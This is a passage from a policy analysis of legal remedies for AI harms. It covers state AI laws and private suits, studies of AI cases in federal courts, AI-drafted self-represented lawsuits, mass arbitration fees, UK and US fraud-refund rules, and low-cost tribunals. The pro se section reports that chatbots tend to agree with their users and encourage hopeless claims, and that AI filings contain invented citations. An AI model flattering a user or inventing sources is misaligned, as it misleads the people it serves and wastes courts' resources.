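Colorado's 2024 AI law expressly rules out private suits. Texas gave its attorney general sole power to enforce the broad AI law it passed in 2025. New York's law on AI companions lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day and does not expressly let users sue. Because a daily penalty does not grow with the number of users, a technical mistake cannot lead to billions of dollars in penalties. But New York's penalty comes to at most $5.5 million a year, which is little for a company with millions of users.

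These laws are too new to judge by their results. xAI and the US Justice Department have already challenged Colorado's law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Older laws on biometric data are a better guide. Texas's law went 13 years without a case before it brought in large settlements, while Washington's has produced nothing comparable.

Private plaintiffs may still sue under older statutes when an AI law gives them no right to sue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* predicts they will argue that breaking an AI law is also a deceptive practice under those statutes, a tactic that has had mixed success in New York. Maine's chatbot law does not specify who can sue but calls a violation an unfair trade practice, which invites private suits. Plaintiffs may still have no way to measure their loss under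 the older law. In a case against the retailer Kohl's over misleading discounts, a federal judge rejected every proposed method of calculating what shoppers should get back.

### Which designs answer the objections

Requiring plaintiffs to show actual harm largely resolves the complaint about lawsuits over technical violations. Adam's Law does this, while SB 243's phrase "injury in fact" is open to interpretation. A legislative committee has described SB 243 as covering people who suffer "actual harm". But Illinois's highest court read the word "aggrieved" in an Illinois law to include people with no injury beyond the violation itself, and California's courts could read SB 243 broadly too.

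How a law words a company's duty matters as much as how it words the remedy. SB 300, a 2026 bill, would have required operators to prevent sexual material from reaching minors, not just to take reasonable measures against it. Business groups objected that, combined with SB 243's right to sue, this would make a company liable for a single failure however careful it had been. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) that, if so, this raised "significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". The bill stalled in August. The businesses had a reasonable point, because no operator can guarantee every answer a chatbot gives. Adam's Law calls for reasonable measures instead.

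Fee-shifting helps address the complaint that settlements benefit lawyers. Under Adam's Law, a child who wins can recover legal fees on top of damages, so the lawyer doesn't have to take them from the child's award. In *California Opens the Courthouse Door*, a post on a blog for companies that face consumer suits, Gonzalez (2026) expects the fees to make individual claims more attractive to lawyers even without fixed damages.

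Adam's Law also addresses part of Solove's concern about budgets. City and county lawyers can sue as well as the attorney general. Penalties go to the office that brings the case or, if that is the attorney general, to a fund for enforcing public rights. This gives public offices some of the financial motive that Goldberg and Hansen dislike in private lawyers. But only a private right to sue helps when officials are unwilling to act, as when a presidential order took the federal employment agency out of age and race cases like Mobley's.

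Neither California law works well when many children each suffer a slight injury. Adam's Law leaves such cases entirely to prosecutors, and SB 243 allows damages that could grow as they did in Illinois. A fixed sum per person, regardless of the number of violations, would be a reasonable compromise. In the example of the missed reminders, $1,000 for each of 100,000 children would come to $100 million instead of $1 billion, which is still enough to interest a lawyer. Legislators could also give companies time to correct missing notices, but not failed crisis referrals.

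## Which AI harms reach court, and what cheap AI-written claims add

Families suing over chatbots and authors suing over pirated books could all name a defendant with money. Most people harmed by AI cannot, and two studies show how this affects who gets a remedy by comparing records of AI harm with what happened afterward.

### Harms on record and harms in court

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched a government archive of federal court opinions for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They discarded opinions in which AI was incidental, leaving 559 from 2006 to April 2026. They developed categories by reading samples, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest.

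| Main subject | Opinions |
|---|---|
| AI used in the court proceedings | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

The largest group, 217 opinions, has little to do with injuries caused by AI. Most of them deal with AI-generated documents that one side had filed. The other 342 opinions are about disputes over AI itself. Corporations were defendants in 265 of them and plaintiffs in 138, often against each other over patents or trade secrets. Individuals were plaintiffs in 150, including 37 class actions.

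Yu and Hutson compared these subjects with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Discrimination makes up 14.9% of the database's incidents but only 22 of the 342 opinions, or 6.4%. (The study gives 4.7%, based on an unexplained total of 469 opinions.) Intellectual property accounts for 135 opinions but only two incidents in the closest database category. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 19.5% of incidents, but the list of court subjects has no category for fraud. The database's fraud category also includes humiliating and sexual images, so it covers two of the harms for which victims have the most trouble finding someone to sue.

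Yu and Hutson conclude that which AI harms reach court depends more on which harms existing laws recognise than on where AI does harm. For discrimination, they point to rules that require proof of intent. This explanation fits constitutional claims better than employment claims like Derek Mobley's, which can rely on disparate impact instead.

The study leaves out state courts, which hear more than 90% of US civil cases, so it misses the Raine family's suit and much of the litigation over Illinois fingerprint clocks. It counts opinions, and a case may produce none if it settles early or several if it runs long. Its two search terms also miss opinions that use "algorithm" instead. The comparison shows that the mix of harms in court differs from the mix in the database, but not how often a harm leads to a lawsuit.

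Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, come closer to measuring that. They used a language model to record what happened after each of 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection. The model's coding of the responses to those incidents matched human coders' 87% of the time.

| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
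| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| Punishment, such as a fine | 114 | 10.8% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |

Affected people and advocacy groups started most of the legal actions, and regulators started only 23. But regulators imposed 101 of the 114 punishments, and Xiao and colleagues found that regulators' cases were far more likely than private ones to bring concrete consequences. Part of the gap arises because regulators can choose strong cases and often fine a company without suing, while private suits take years. The data stop in December 2024, when Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies had just begun, so they don't include her settlement 13 months later. Fines also usually go to the state rather than to the people harmed.

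Because AIAAIC relies on press coverage, it probably overstates how often a harm leads to any consequence. A scam call with a cloned voice that costs one family $8,000 seldom makes the news.

Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, argues that private suits already regulate AI because they determine which injuries count and who can seek a remedy. She worries that a few courts, hearing cases from similar plaintiffs, will set rules that affect many people who aren't part of those cases.

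### Suing without a lawyer

AI might narrow the gap between harms and lawsuits by making it cheaper to sue. People who can't afford a lawyer can now ask a chatbot to draft a complaint, and federal court records show many more people representing themselves in lawsuits they file.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted non-prisoner cases in which at least one side had no lawyer. Such cases averaged 23,210 a year from fiscal 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025, rising from about 11% of filings to 16.8%. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. It was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and similar cases, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and there was little growth in fields such as patents. Filings by people with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have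 sued.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise and reported that 22.3% of plaintiffs had no lawyer in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. By 2025 self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points after adjustment for earlier trends.

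Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to explanations other than chatbots for the increase in lawsuits, namely rising household debt and reduced federal enforcement. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or cut back 42 enforcement actions. The comparison with prisoners doesn't rule out these explanations, because neither change would affect prisoners in the same way. If reduced enforcement did lead people to sue, private lawsuits were filling in for public enforcement, as Scholz argued they could.

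Growing debt alone doesn't explain the timing well. The self-represented share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, when debts were already growing, and then rose to 14.5% and 16.8%. Georgetown Law distrusts the AI detector that Shah and Levy used. But the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints filed before 2023, compared with 18% of the sample from early 2026, so false positives probably explain little of the increase. AI has very likely contributed to the surge, though nobody has measured how many of these suits it caused.

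### Did more people get paid?

Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is roughly two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23% of outcomes, while outright wins stayed below 1%. Court records do not show what the settlements paid, and some may have paid nothing.

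Complaints that look AI-written do worse in court. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints with sentences of similar length, varied vocabulary and words common in chatbot output. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged complaints cited more law. The measure is a proxy for AI use, and people with weaker cases may be more likely to use chatbots.

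Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports Cohen-Sasson's explanation that AI removes two filters. The work of drafting a complaint used to put people off, and a lawyer might have told them the case was hopeless, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. One defence lawyer described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The judge struck most of them and dismissed the case. The defence lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

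Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son, and none took the case. He used AI to draft the complaints and has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them.

First-time plaintiffs wrote 79% of the flagged complaints, but repeat plaintiffs are common in consumer cases. Shipkevich PLLC reports that about 11,400 people filed the 13,620 consumer suits that WebRecon counted in 2025, and that 44% of those who sued in December had sued before.

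Cheap drafting helps most with a claim against a known company and does little against a robocaller whom nobody can trace. Federal courts also generally refuse to let a person without a lawyer represent a class, so plaintiffs who use AI in place of a lawyer usually cannot combine their small claims in a class action.

### The same number of judges

Each new case also brings more paperwork. Self-represented cases produced an average of 16.9 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in their first 180 days before ChatGPT, and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose 158%. Cases with lawyers became busier too, with entries up 23%, so self-represented litigants are not the only source of the added work.

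Courts have not visibly slowed. About the same share of self-represented cases ends within 180 days as before the pandemic. But filings rose 79% between the earlier average and fiscal 2025, and if cases last as long as they used to, the number pending will eventually rise by about as much. Congress, which sets the number of federal judges, has added few since 1990, and the courts' current guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. Colorado's federal court expects civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), though immigration petitions are a large part of that.

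State courts probably face more AI-written claims. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases. That figure includes suits filed by lawyers.

Invented citations add work because somebody has to look up each case to discover that it does not exist. A database of rulings on improper AI use recorded 52 in February 2026, up from two a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Courts had fined at least 24 people who represented themselves. Lawyers for mortgage companies describe the same problem in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026).

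Judges can restrict filings by individuals who abuse the system. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing his own papers after he "flooded" a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Florida judges rebuking a licensed family lawyer for "frivolous, scattershot arguments" that AI had generated. An order against one person works when that person is responsible for the problem, but it does not stop 20,000 new plaintiffs from filing once each.

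### Mass arbitration, an earlier attempt at bulk claims

Lawyers had already found a way to bring thousands of small claims one by one, using contracts that companies wrote to stop customers from suing together. Many consumer and employment contracts send disputes to *arbitration*, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, and usually add a *class-action waiver*, a promise not to join a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against such waivers. Hardly anyone would arbitrate over $30, so the waivers protected companies well.

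Companies often agreed to pay most of the fees so that their arbitration clauses would be fair enough for courts to enforce. Lawyers then signed up thousands of clients and filed every claim at once.

Thousands of couriers claimed that DoorDash, a food delivery company, had misclassified them as contractors and underpaid them. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) was to handle the cases but closed them after DoorDash refused to pay its share of the fees. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), Judge William Alsup ordered the company to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. At $1,900 a case, the fees came to about $9.5 million before any arbitrator had heard a claim.

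Amazon received about 75,000 arbitration demands from owners of its Echo speakers, who alleged that the Alexa voice assistant had recorded them without permission, and it faced tens of millions of dollars in fees. In 2021 it removed the arbitration clause from its terms and let customers sue in court. In July 2025, a federal judge in Seattle certified a nationwide class of Alexa users in a similar case.

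### What the fees are worth

Suppose 5,000 people each claim $500 from an AI company, for a total of $2.5 million. The table compares the company's fees under three arrangements. In the third, an arbitrator hears claims in groups of 50, and the company pays one $1,900 fee per group.

| Arrangement | Company's fees | Per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $1,900 for each case | $9.5 million | $1,900 |
| One flat fee of $8,125 at the start | $8,125 | $1.63 |
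| Groups of 50, one $1,900 fee each | $190,000 | $38 |

In the first row, the company saves $7 million by paying everyone in full on the first day. Paying in full would save money even if nearly all the claims were bad. If each had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the company would expect to lose $250,000 in awards but would still owe $9.5 million in fees. Like Illinois's damages for each fingerprint scan, the fees grow with the number of claims, regardless of the harm. If the claimants' lawyers advance a $200 filing fee for each client, they must also find $1 million before they recover anything.

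The second row reflects a change in the AAA's rules. Since January 2024, it has charged a company $8,125 at the start of a mass arbitration, meaning 25 or more similar claims with the same or coordinated lawyers, while the claimants together pay $3,125. Further fees are due only if cases go ahead. This gives the two sides time to negotiate and lets an arbitrator remove defective claims first, but it also removes most of the early pressure on the company.

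Courts have allowed some of the companies' defences and rejected others. Samsung owed the AAA more than $4 million in fees over 35,651 claims that its phones had scanned faces in breach of Illinois's biometric law, but it agreed to pay only a small fraction. The Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung in 2024, holding that the claimants had not proved they had arbitration agreements and that a judge could not order the company to pay the fees in any case. A few months later, the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration terms in *Heckman v. Live Nation*. Under those terms, decisions in a few test cases could bind customers who had no chance to take part in them.

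### Waivers in AI companies' terms

AI companies wrote their terms after these fights. OpenAI's US consumer terms from December 2024 required arbitration and barred class actions, though new users could opt out within 30 days. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers filed similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration body would hear them in batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch (third row of the table).

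Batching arbitration demands weakens the case that cheap AI drafting will help users. A law firm could use a chatbot to prepare 5,000 demands for little more than the cost of preparing 50. Each additional demand would have cost the company $1,900 under the old fees, but it adds $38 in a full batch of 50. The firm would still have to find and sign up every client, which a class action does not require. Batching can help people with good claims, because one arbitrator can hear 50 similar cases together, but it gives the company less reason to settle the other 4,950 quickly.

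X's terms also include a class-action waiver, so the dispute over whether users accepted those terms could affect whether the people suing xAI over Grok's images can proceed as a class. Yu and Hutson found that defendants repeatedly used arbitration clauses to keep AI disputes out of court.

The waivers generally bind only people who agreed to them. A woman who has no X account but appears in a Grok image can still join a class action, and so can an author whose book was used to train a model. A ChatGPT user with a small complaint about the product usually cannot unless they opted out of the waiver in time, even though the company has their account details and conversation records.

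## Payment and decisions without a court: bank refunds, domain-name panels and small-claims tribunals

Batching cuts the cost of arbitrating small claims, but banks settle many more small disputes with less work. A customer who reports a fraudulent $40 card charge usually gets the money back without hiring a lawyer, attending a hearing or identifying the thief.

### Card fraud

US federal law caps a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised charges at $50, and the card networks usually waive even that. A bank that suspects the customer made the charge has to prove it. Debit card holders have weaker protection. They can lose up to $50 if they report a lost card within two business days of noticing, up to $500 if they take longer, and potentially more if they go over 60 days without reporting a fraudulent payment on their statement.

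The bank can then try to pass the loss on through a *chargeback*, which reverses the payment. The bank that issued the card credits the customer and sends the dispute through Visa or Mastercard to the shop's bank, which takes the money back from the shop. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides, and the loser pays a fee of several hundred dollars. Nobody needs a court order, because banks and shops agree to the network's rules to take cards. Some customers abuse the system by disputing purchases they really made.

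Because banks bear the loss at the start, they have a reason to prevent it. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares how different countries handled complaints about cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a complaint had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, while US banks spent less on security and had less fraud.

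The card networks used the same idea in October 2015, when they began charging the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in US shops to whichever side had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at shops with chip readers. Much of the fraud moved online, where a thief needs only the card number.

British banks must also refund unauthorised payments. They refunded customers in over 98% of cases in the first half of 2025, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts card fraud at 5.7p for every £100 spent in 2025, down from 8.4p in 2016. Banks say they stopped another £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud, more than twice the £595 million that criminals took.

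Criminals now steal from many more cards but take less from each. The average card loss fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while cases reached a record 3.78 million. Hardly anyone would sue over £158, so without automatic refunds most of these victims would get nothing.

### Tricked transfers in the United States

A bank generally owes nothing to a customer like the father who sent $8,000 to a caller with his daughter's cloned voice, because he sent the money himself. The US law on electronic payments protects customers when somebody else moves their money without permission. If a thief had used the father's password to send the $8,000, his bank would have owed him nearly all of it. Bank wires mostly fall under state commercial law, which usually has the same result.

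Americans told the FTC that they lost about $2.1 billion to fraud by bank transfer in 2024, more than by any other payment method. Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, has required its members to refund victims of some impostor scams since 2023, but it does not publish the full criteria. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Zelle's operator and three of the banks in December 2024 over their handling of fraud, but dropped the case three months later. A bill that would have split these losses between the sending and receiving banks died in Congress at the end of 2024.

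### Britain's refund rule

In Britain, fraud in which the victim authorises the payment is called *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*. Until 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68% of their customers' losses and other firms 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. Critics called the system a refund "lottery" (The Independent, *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*).

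Since 7 October 2024, every bank and payment firm that offers accounts on Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, has had to refund scammed individuals, very small businesses and charities. The Bank of England applied similar requirements to CHAPS, a system for large payments. The sending bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 a claim, and can deduct up to £100. It recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. If the father lived in Britain and sent £8,000, his bank could pay him £7,900 and collect £3,950 from the scammer's bank.

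Receiving banks had generally paid nothing under the voluntary code, although scammers need an account to collect a transfer. The rule gives banks a reason to find and close accounts that criminals use. The PSR had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after industry objections, The Paypers reports. Frontier Economics found that the lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims.

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly careless in ignoring relevant warnings, reporting the scam late or refusing to answer questions. It cannot use this exception, or deduct the £100, if a vulnerability such as illness materially reduced the customer's ability to resist the scam. Customers must claim within 13 months. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, or ordinary disputes over poor goods or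 workmanship. If the caller using the cloned voice had asked the father to send the money to a foreign bank, he would have no right to a refund under the rule.

### What victims got back

In the rule's first year, banks refunded £173 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. Customers made about 269,000 claims, around 15% fewer than in the previous year, and 188,000 of them were eligible, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026).

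PSR (2026) reports that refunds had reached £316 million on about 301,500 eligible claims by the end of March 2026. The average refund was about £1,050, which helps a victim but is too little to interest most lawyers. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35.

The 88% figure leaves out about 137,000 claims that banks judged ineligible, nearly a third of the total. Including losses outside the rule lowers the refund rate.

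| Losses counted | Refunded before the rule | Refunded since |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims only (PSR) | No comparable figure | 88% |
| Scam losses over Faster Payments (Frontier Economics) | 54% | 65% |
| All tricked transfers, including business and foreign ones (UK Finance) | 56% in 2024 | 61% in 2025 |

The share refunded also varies with the scam and the bank. In 2025 victims got back 78% of the money they lost to sellers who never delivered, but 48% of the money they lost to fake investments. Frontier Economics found that individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, though differences in record-keeping explain part of that gap.

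Which? (2025), a consumer group, heard from victims whose banks had wrongly told them they were ineligible for a refund. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers and can make a decision that binds the bank. In 2025 the ombudsman sided with customers in more than 40% of complaints against some banks. But only about half of scam victims ask for a refund, according to a PSR survey, and 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025.

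### Whether fraud fell

Frontier Economics estimates that scam payments over Faster Payments were 21% lower by value in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance reports that losses from transfers people were tricked into making rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million, and that cases rose 7%, to 248,070.

Frontier Economics assigned each scam to the month when the victim paid, while UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it. Victims of fake investments may take 18 months to report them, so many cases in UK Finance's 2025 total began before the rule. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total barely changed, from about £352 million in 2023 to £355 million in 2025, but it includes payments abroad and by larger businesses, which the rule does not cover.

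The delay explains less as time passes, and most cases from the first half of 2026 should involve payments made after October 2024. In those six months, victims lost £316 million through transfers they were tricked into making, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Transfers that the rule leaves out, such as payments abroad and between accounts at the same bank, had already risen sharply in 2025 (Which?, 2026), so they may account for part of the increase. But losses that the rule covers may also be rising again, even if it reduced them at first.

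Comparing banks gives the best evidence that the rule worked. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that ratio by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest ratios cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with unusually high ratios might have improved anyway, but many told the evaluators that they had strengthened their checks because they might have to pay refunds.

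Some of the fall came before the rule started. Losses in the first half of 2024 were 18% lower than a year earlier, according to the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026). Banks knew the rule was coming, so they may have acted early. Because the rule applied to every bank at once, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

Neither UK Finance nor the PSR counts cloned-voice scams separately. Most would probably fall under impersonation, which cost victims £92.4 million in 2025. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police, and losses to other impersonators, were both the lowest since 2020. So voice cloning had not caused a visible rise in these categories by 2025, though it may have helped criminals sell fake investments.

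### Careless customers, new channels and platforms

Banks worried that customers who expected a refund would take less care. In the first 18 months, banks rejected about 3% of claims for carelessness, and that share has not grown. Firms told Frontier Economics that the exception for careless customers was hard to use, so the share is an imperfect measure of carelessness. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims on this ground, and others rejected none. False claims by customers made up 0.5% of claims by value, though a few firms suspect more. Low awareness of the refund rule may also explain why customers have not become careless. If so, carelessness could still increase as more people hear about the rule.

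The evidence that fraud moved elsewhere is stronger. Losses on transfers abroad from personal accounts were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million to about £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but they were already growing steadily before the rule began.

This shift to foreign transfers could cancel most of the gain. Frontier Economics sets the £73 million fall in fraud against £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for banks, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding an assumed £18 million fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracting the whole £39 million rise in foreign transfers, gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The evaluators think the true figure is higher because AI and online payments would otherwise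 have increased fraud, which is plausible, but they could not measure this effect.

Banks also object that they pay for scams that start on other companies' services. According to UK Finance, 66% of cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text. The cases that began online accounted for only 32% of losses, and those that began by phone or text for 28%, because many online scams involve small purchases. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but there is also evidence that platforms could do more. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements.

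The refund rule gives a platform no financial reason to make that effort. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use, which may embarrass some companies but will not charge them anything. EU negotiators went further in November 2025, agreeing on payment rules that could make a platform that ignored a warning about fraudulent content repay the bank that refunded the victim.

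### Australia's duties for platforms and phone companies

Australia chose to have companies share duties to combat scams rather than require automatic refunds. Its Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, covers banks, phone companies and digital platforms once the government designates each sector. Companies must then take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and the maximum penalty for a company exceeds A$50 million. The government plans to send disputes that companies cannot settle to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an ombudsman service that is free for consumers. Victims can also sue for damages.

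The father could in principle recover money from the phone company that carried the cloned voice, which he could not do under the British rule. But he would need to show that a company had failed in its duty, and most of the evidence would be in the company's records. If his bank, his phone company and the scammer's bank all blamed one another, he could wait a long time. Under the British rule he avoids that dispute because his own bank pays him first and then recovers half from the scammer's bank.

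There is no record of refunds under the Australian law to compare with Britain's. Reported scam losses in Australia fell 26% in 2024, to about A$2 billion, before Parliament passed the law, so a large fall is possible without compulsory refunds. The government credited closer cooperation between companies and its National Anti-Scam Centre.

### Three fast tribunals

A bank can refund a payment without deciding much about who was right, but disputes over a web address, a copied photograph or a deleted post need somebody to judge them. Three systems try to judge these disputes more cheaply than a court.

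| | Domain-name panels | US Copyright Claims Board | EU content-dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload | 6,168 complaints at WIPO in 2024 | A few hundred claims a year | Over 1,800 disputes about three platforms in half a year |
| Time | About 60 days | Often a year or more if contested | 90 days, or up to 180 if complex |
| Cost to the complainant | $1,500 for up to five names | $100 | Free or a small fee |
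| Strongest remedy | Transfer or cancellation of the name | $30,000 | A non-binding decision |
| Usual outcome | Complainant wins over 90% of decided cases | Claim ends without a decision | User wins about half |

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, runs the best-known domain-name panels. They follow a policy that ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, adopted in 1999. A trademark owner must show that the domain name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. The registrant has 20 days to respond, but most do not respond.

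The decision takes effect because everyone who registers a covered name agrees to the policy in the registration contract. ICANN's contracts require registrars, the companies that sell the names, to carry out the panels' decisions. The registrar waits ten business days and then transfers the name unless the registrant has sued. The owner of a bank's trademark can therefore take over a fake site's domain name without finding the person who built the site.

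But panels cannot award damages, and only trademark owners can complain, so a person cheated by the fake bank gets nothing. A new name may cost a scammer about $10, compared with the $1,500 fee, and many fraudulent sites do their damage long before 60 days have passed. The panels work best when the name itself is valuable, as with a well-known brand, but spammers could replace a name much more easily than they could replace a bank.

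The Copyright Claims Board opened in June 2022 as part of the US Copyright Office. Three officers hear claims online, and people can take part without a lawyer. The officers can award up to $15,000 per work in statutory damages and $30,000 in total. The same limits apply to claims about false takedown notices.

Because the US Constitution protects the right to a court and a jury, the board can decide a case only if the defendant doesn't object. A person who receives a claim has 60 days to opt out. If they do, a claimant who wants to continue must sue in federal court. Someone who ignores the claim can lose by default. If the loser doesn't pay, the winner can ask a federal court to turn the decision into a judgment, but that doesn't help against someone with no money.

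The board issued only a few dozen final decisions in its first three years. Most claims fail before the defendant can opt out, because the claimant does not describe the infringement properly or does not deliver the claim to the defendant in time. The claimant must also name the defendant, so they cannot bring a claim against an anonymous copier.

The board also limits each copyright owner to 30 cases a year. By comparison, Strike 3 filed 4,088 federal suits in 2025. The limit stops one company from filing claims in bulk, but it also prevents a photographer whose work appears on hundreds of websites from pursuing most of them there.

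Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can take a dispute over a platform's content decision to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Both the person whose post the platform removed and the person who reported a post that it left up can complain. The platform must take part in good faith and usually pays its own costs and the body's fee, even if it wins, but it does not have to obey the decision.

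The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. People choose which cases to bring, so this figure doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. Some platforms also lose by default, because Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, rules for the user if the platform doesn't send it the disputed material. The bodies also have a reason to favour users, who choose where to take their cases and pay little or nothing.

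Platforms' own appeal systems handle far more disputes. According to the Commission, EU users appealed about 165 million moderation decisions over roughly two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. YouTube's copyright dispute system also resolves nearly all disputes before anyone goes to court. An outside body can correct some of the remaining mistakes, but only if the platform accepts its decision. The outside body's 90-day limit is also too long for someone trying to get a sexual deepfake taken down, which the US Take It Down Act requires platforms to do within 48 hours.
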